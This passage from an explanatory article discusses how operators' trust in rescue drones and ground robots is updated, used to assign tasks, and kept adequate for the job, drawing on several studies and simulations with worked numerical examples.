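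The weights *s*, *f*, *ŝ* and *f̂* differ from person to person. Suppose an operator has an *ŝ* of 5 and starts with α = 2 and β = 2, so trust in the drone is 0.5. A colleague reports a trust of 0.9 in the drone. If the operator's trust in the colleague is 0.8, α increases by 5 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 1.6, and the operator's trust in the drone rises to 0.64. If the operator's trust in the colleague is only 0.2, trust in the drone rises to 0.55.

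Under this rule, a colleague's report of 0.9 has the same effect whether the colleague has seen the robot in one room or a hundred. If the colleague repeats the report without having seen anything new, the operator's trust rises again, from 0.64 to 0.70. Two operators can also count the same evidence twice when one passes on an opinion that came partly from the other. People may well count evidence twice, in which case the rule describes them correctly, but a team could avoid the problem by exchanging results instead of opinions. A result such as "It found eight of ten dummies in clear rooms" is harder to count twice than "I trust it", and it also includes the conditions.

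Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people and two simulated drones, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. In each of 15 sessions, the partners were randomly assigned one drone each. Each person had three seconds to check each of ten locations for threats, and then saw how many the drone had got right. The partners exchanged trust ratings for the drones they had just used, and each then rated their partner's drone. The model assumes that people report their trust honestly, and the partners had a reason to do so because they shared a bonus based on the team's performance.

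The model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that ignored teammates' reports had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. Guo and colleagues set the weights using these same ratings, so the errors show how closely the models fit known ratings, not how well they predict new ones. Part of the full model's advantage comes from its flexibility, since it had six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, compared with four for the simpler version, and only 16 ratings to fit.

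System-wide trust could explain some of the rest. In every session, people worked with one drone while hearing about the other. If a bad session with their own drone made them doubt both, the change could appear in the full model as an effect of the partner's report, because the model has no term for doubt that spreads from one drone to the other. Adding that term and predicting ratings from later sessions would help separate the two effects.

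### Matching robots to jobs

Once an operator has beliefs about several robots, the operator can use them to divide the work. *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* represents trust as the probability that a particular person or robot will complete a particular task. In an invented example with two jobs, the true probabilities are:

| Robot | Search the third floor | Check the stairwell for gas |
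|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ground robot | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Each robot can do one job. If the drone searches and the ground robot checks for gas, the team completes 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 jobs on average. If they swap jobs, the team completes 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

Suppose the operator knows all these figures except the drone's skill at searching, and estimates it by starting from α = 2 and β = 2 and counting results. The drone finds a dummy in only one of three practice rooms, so the estimate is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. The correct assignment now seems to give an expected 0.43 + 0.7 = 1.13 successful jobs, less than the 1.2 from swapping, so the operator swaps the robots. This one mistake about the drone's searching lowers the chance of success at both jobs, from 0.8 to 0.6 for the search and from 0.7 to 0.6 for the gas check. If the results are independent, the chance that both jobs succeed drops from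 0.56 to 0.36.

A drone this good would find at most one dummy in three rooms about one time in ten, so the mistake would not be rare. It could also persist, because a drone that gets no more searches can't improve its record.

Some larger mistakes do not affect this choice. If the operator underrates the drone by the same amount at both jobs, both assignments look worse by the same amount, and the better one still ranks first. The same is true if one failed search makes the operator doubt both robots equally as searchers. But these errors matter if a firefighter could do one of the jobs instead, because the operator would then be comparing underrated robots with a person.

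Skill is not the only consideration. Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026), in *PA-SaR*, a simulation of search-and-rescue robots, use software to assign jobs by this score:

score = (value of the job × robot's capability) − distance − penalty for overlapping searches

If a search is worth 40 and there is no overlap, a robot 20 squares away with a capability of 0.8 scores 12, while one 5 squares away with a capability of 0.5 scores 15 and gets the job. The people in Bristol who called the nearer rover may have been making a similar trade-off. In the simulation, the researchers set each robot's capability before the mission and it never changes, so the software can't correct a mistaken value when the robot fails.

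Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, propose a model that updates trust according to the gap between expected and actual performance. They compared it with five earlier trust models, including the Beta model and OPTIMo, and with allocation that ignored trust. The teams ranged from two people and two robots to ten of each. Their model raised the share of tasks completed successfully and reduced errors and average completion time.

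These results support using trust to assign work, but they don't show which model best describes what people believe. Rewarding robots for beating expectations could also rank them wrongly. A weak robot with a poor reputation may beat expectations while a strong one with an excellent reputation falls short of them, even though the strong one is still the better choice.

### Enough trust for the job

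In the allocation example, the operator assigns the robots correctly whenever the estimate of the drone's search skill is above 0.5. Estimates of 0.55 and 0.95 lead to the same choice, although the true value is 0.8. Webb and Hunt argue for a similar standard they call trust satisficing, in which a team keeps trust high enough for the task. They expect the required level to change during a mission. For example, cooperation may need more trust when a decision is morally sensitive.

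Webb and Hunt propose three responses when trust in a robot doesn't match what the task requires. The team can raise trust by repairing it after a failure or building it up. It can lower trust when a robot's abilities no longer suit the task, as when smoke reaches a drone that relies on an ordinary camera. Or it can reduce the trust the task requires by giving people more control of the robot or reassigning the work. If a robot has to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian get out, Webb and Hunt would have it refer the decision to a person.

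This is more practical than aiming for exact calibration, which operators rarely have enough evidence to achieve. If a drone finds the person in eight of ten tests, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. But an estimate that is good enough for one decision can be harmful in the next. An operator who puts the drone's success rate at 95 per cent will give it the right job, but may then see no need for a crew to recheck the floor, even though the drone has missed one person in five.

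Satisficing can't fully replace calibration, because a team has to know roughly how competent a robot is to decide whether to raise or lower trust. Even an accurate measurement of the operator's trust doesn't show how competent the robot is. Giving people more control also takes attention, which is scarce when one person directs several machines, as in the Brisbane missions. Webb and Hunt's proposed framework still needs to be tested as a whole.

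Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and machines, emphasize interdependence, or how each teammate's work depends on the others'. On this view, a designer should first ask what the drone operator needs from the ground robot and what the medics need from both, then make sure that each can see, predict and influence the work they depend on. Trust matters, but if teammates can't do these things, even the right amount of trust won't make up for it.

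### Searching faster and rescuing fewer

Dimša and colleagues compared two teams of four robots on 100 simulated maps, each with ten victims and a spreading fire. All four robots could explore, but only one could lead people to an exit. In one team, a software supervisor shared information and assigned jobs, while in the other each robot worked independently. The experiment doesn't show how a human supervisor would perform.

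The supervised team explored both 50 and 90 per cent of the map sooner than the unsupervised team, but rescued fewer people, averaging 2.21 per run against 2.83. The simulation created a rescue job only when the rescue robot itself detected someone, not when one of the other three robots did, so faster exploration could do little to increase rescues. This doesn't explain why the supervised team rescued fewer people, and Dimša and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The supervisor kept the robots further apart, which may have drawn the rescue robot away from people it would otherwise have detected.

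An operator watching the map fill in would probably have judged the supervised team more competent. That team was better at exploring, but not at rescuing. Trusting the three explorers more would not have helped, because nothing connected what they found to the robot that could act on it.

In another of the simulations, all the robots could rescue people, and the researchers compared two ways of leading them out. Some robots always led, heading for the exit and waiting whenever the person fell too far behind. Others could also go back towards a person who was not keeping up. Teams of four adaptive robots rescued 3.08 people on average, compared with 2.34 for teams of four that always led. Increasing the adaptive team to six robots raised the average only to 3.35. The simulated people followed rules that the researchers had chosen, so real evacuees might respond differently. But a fire department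 that judged robots only by how quickly they covered a building would miss this difference in skill, so it would also need to count how many people the robots found and reached, and how many got out.
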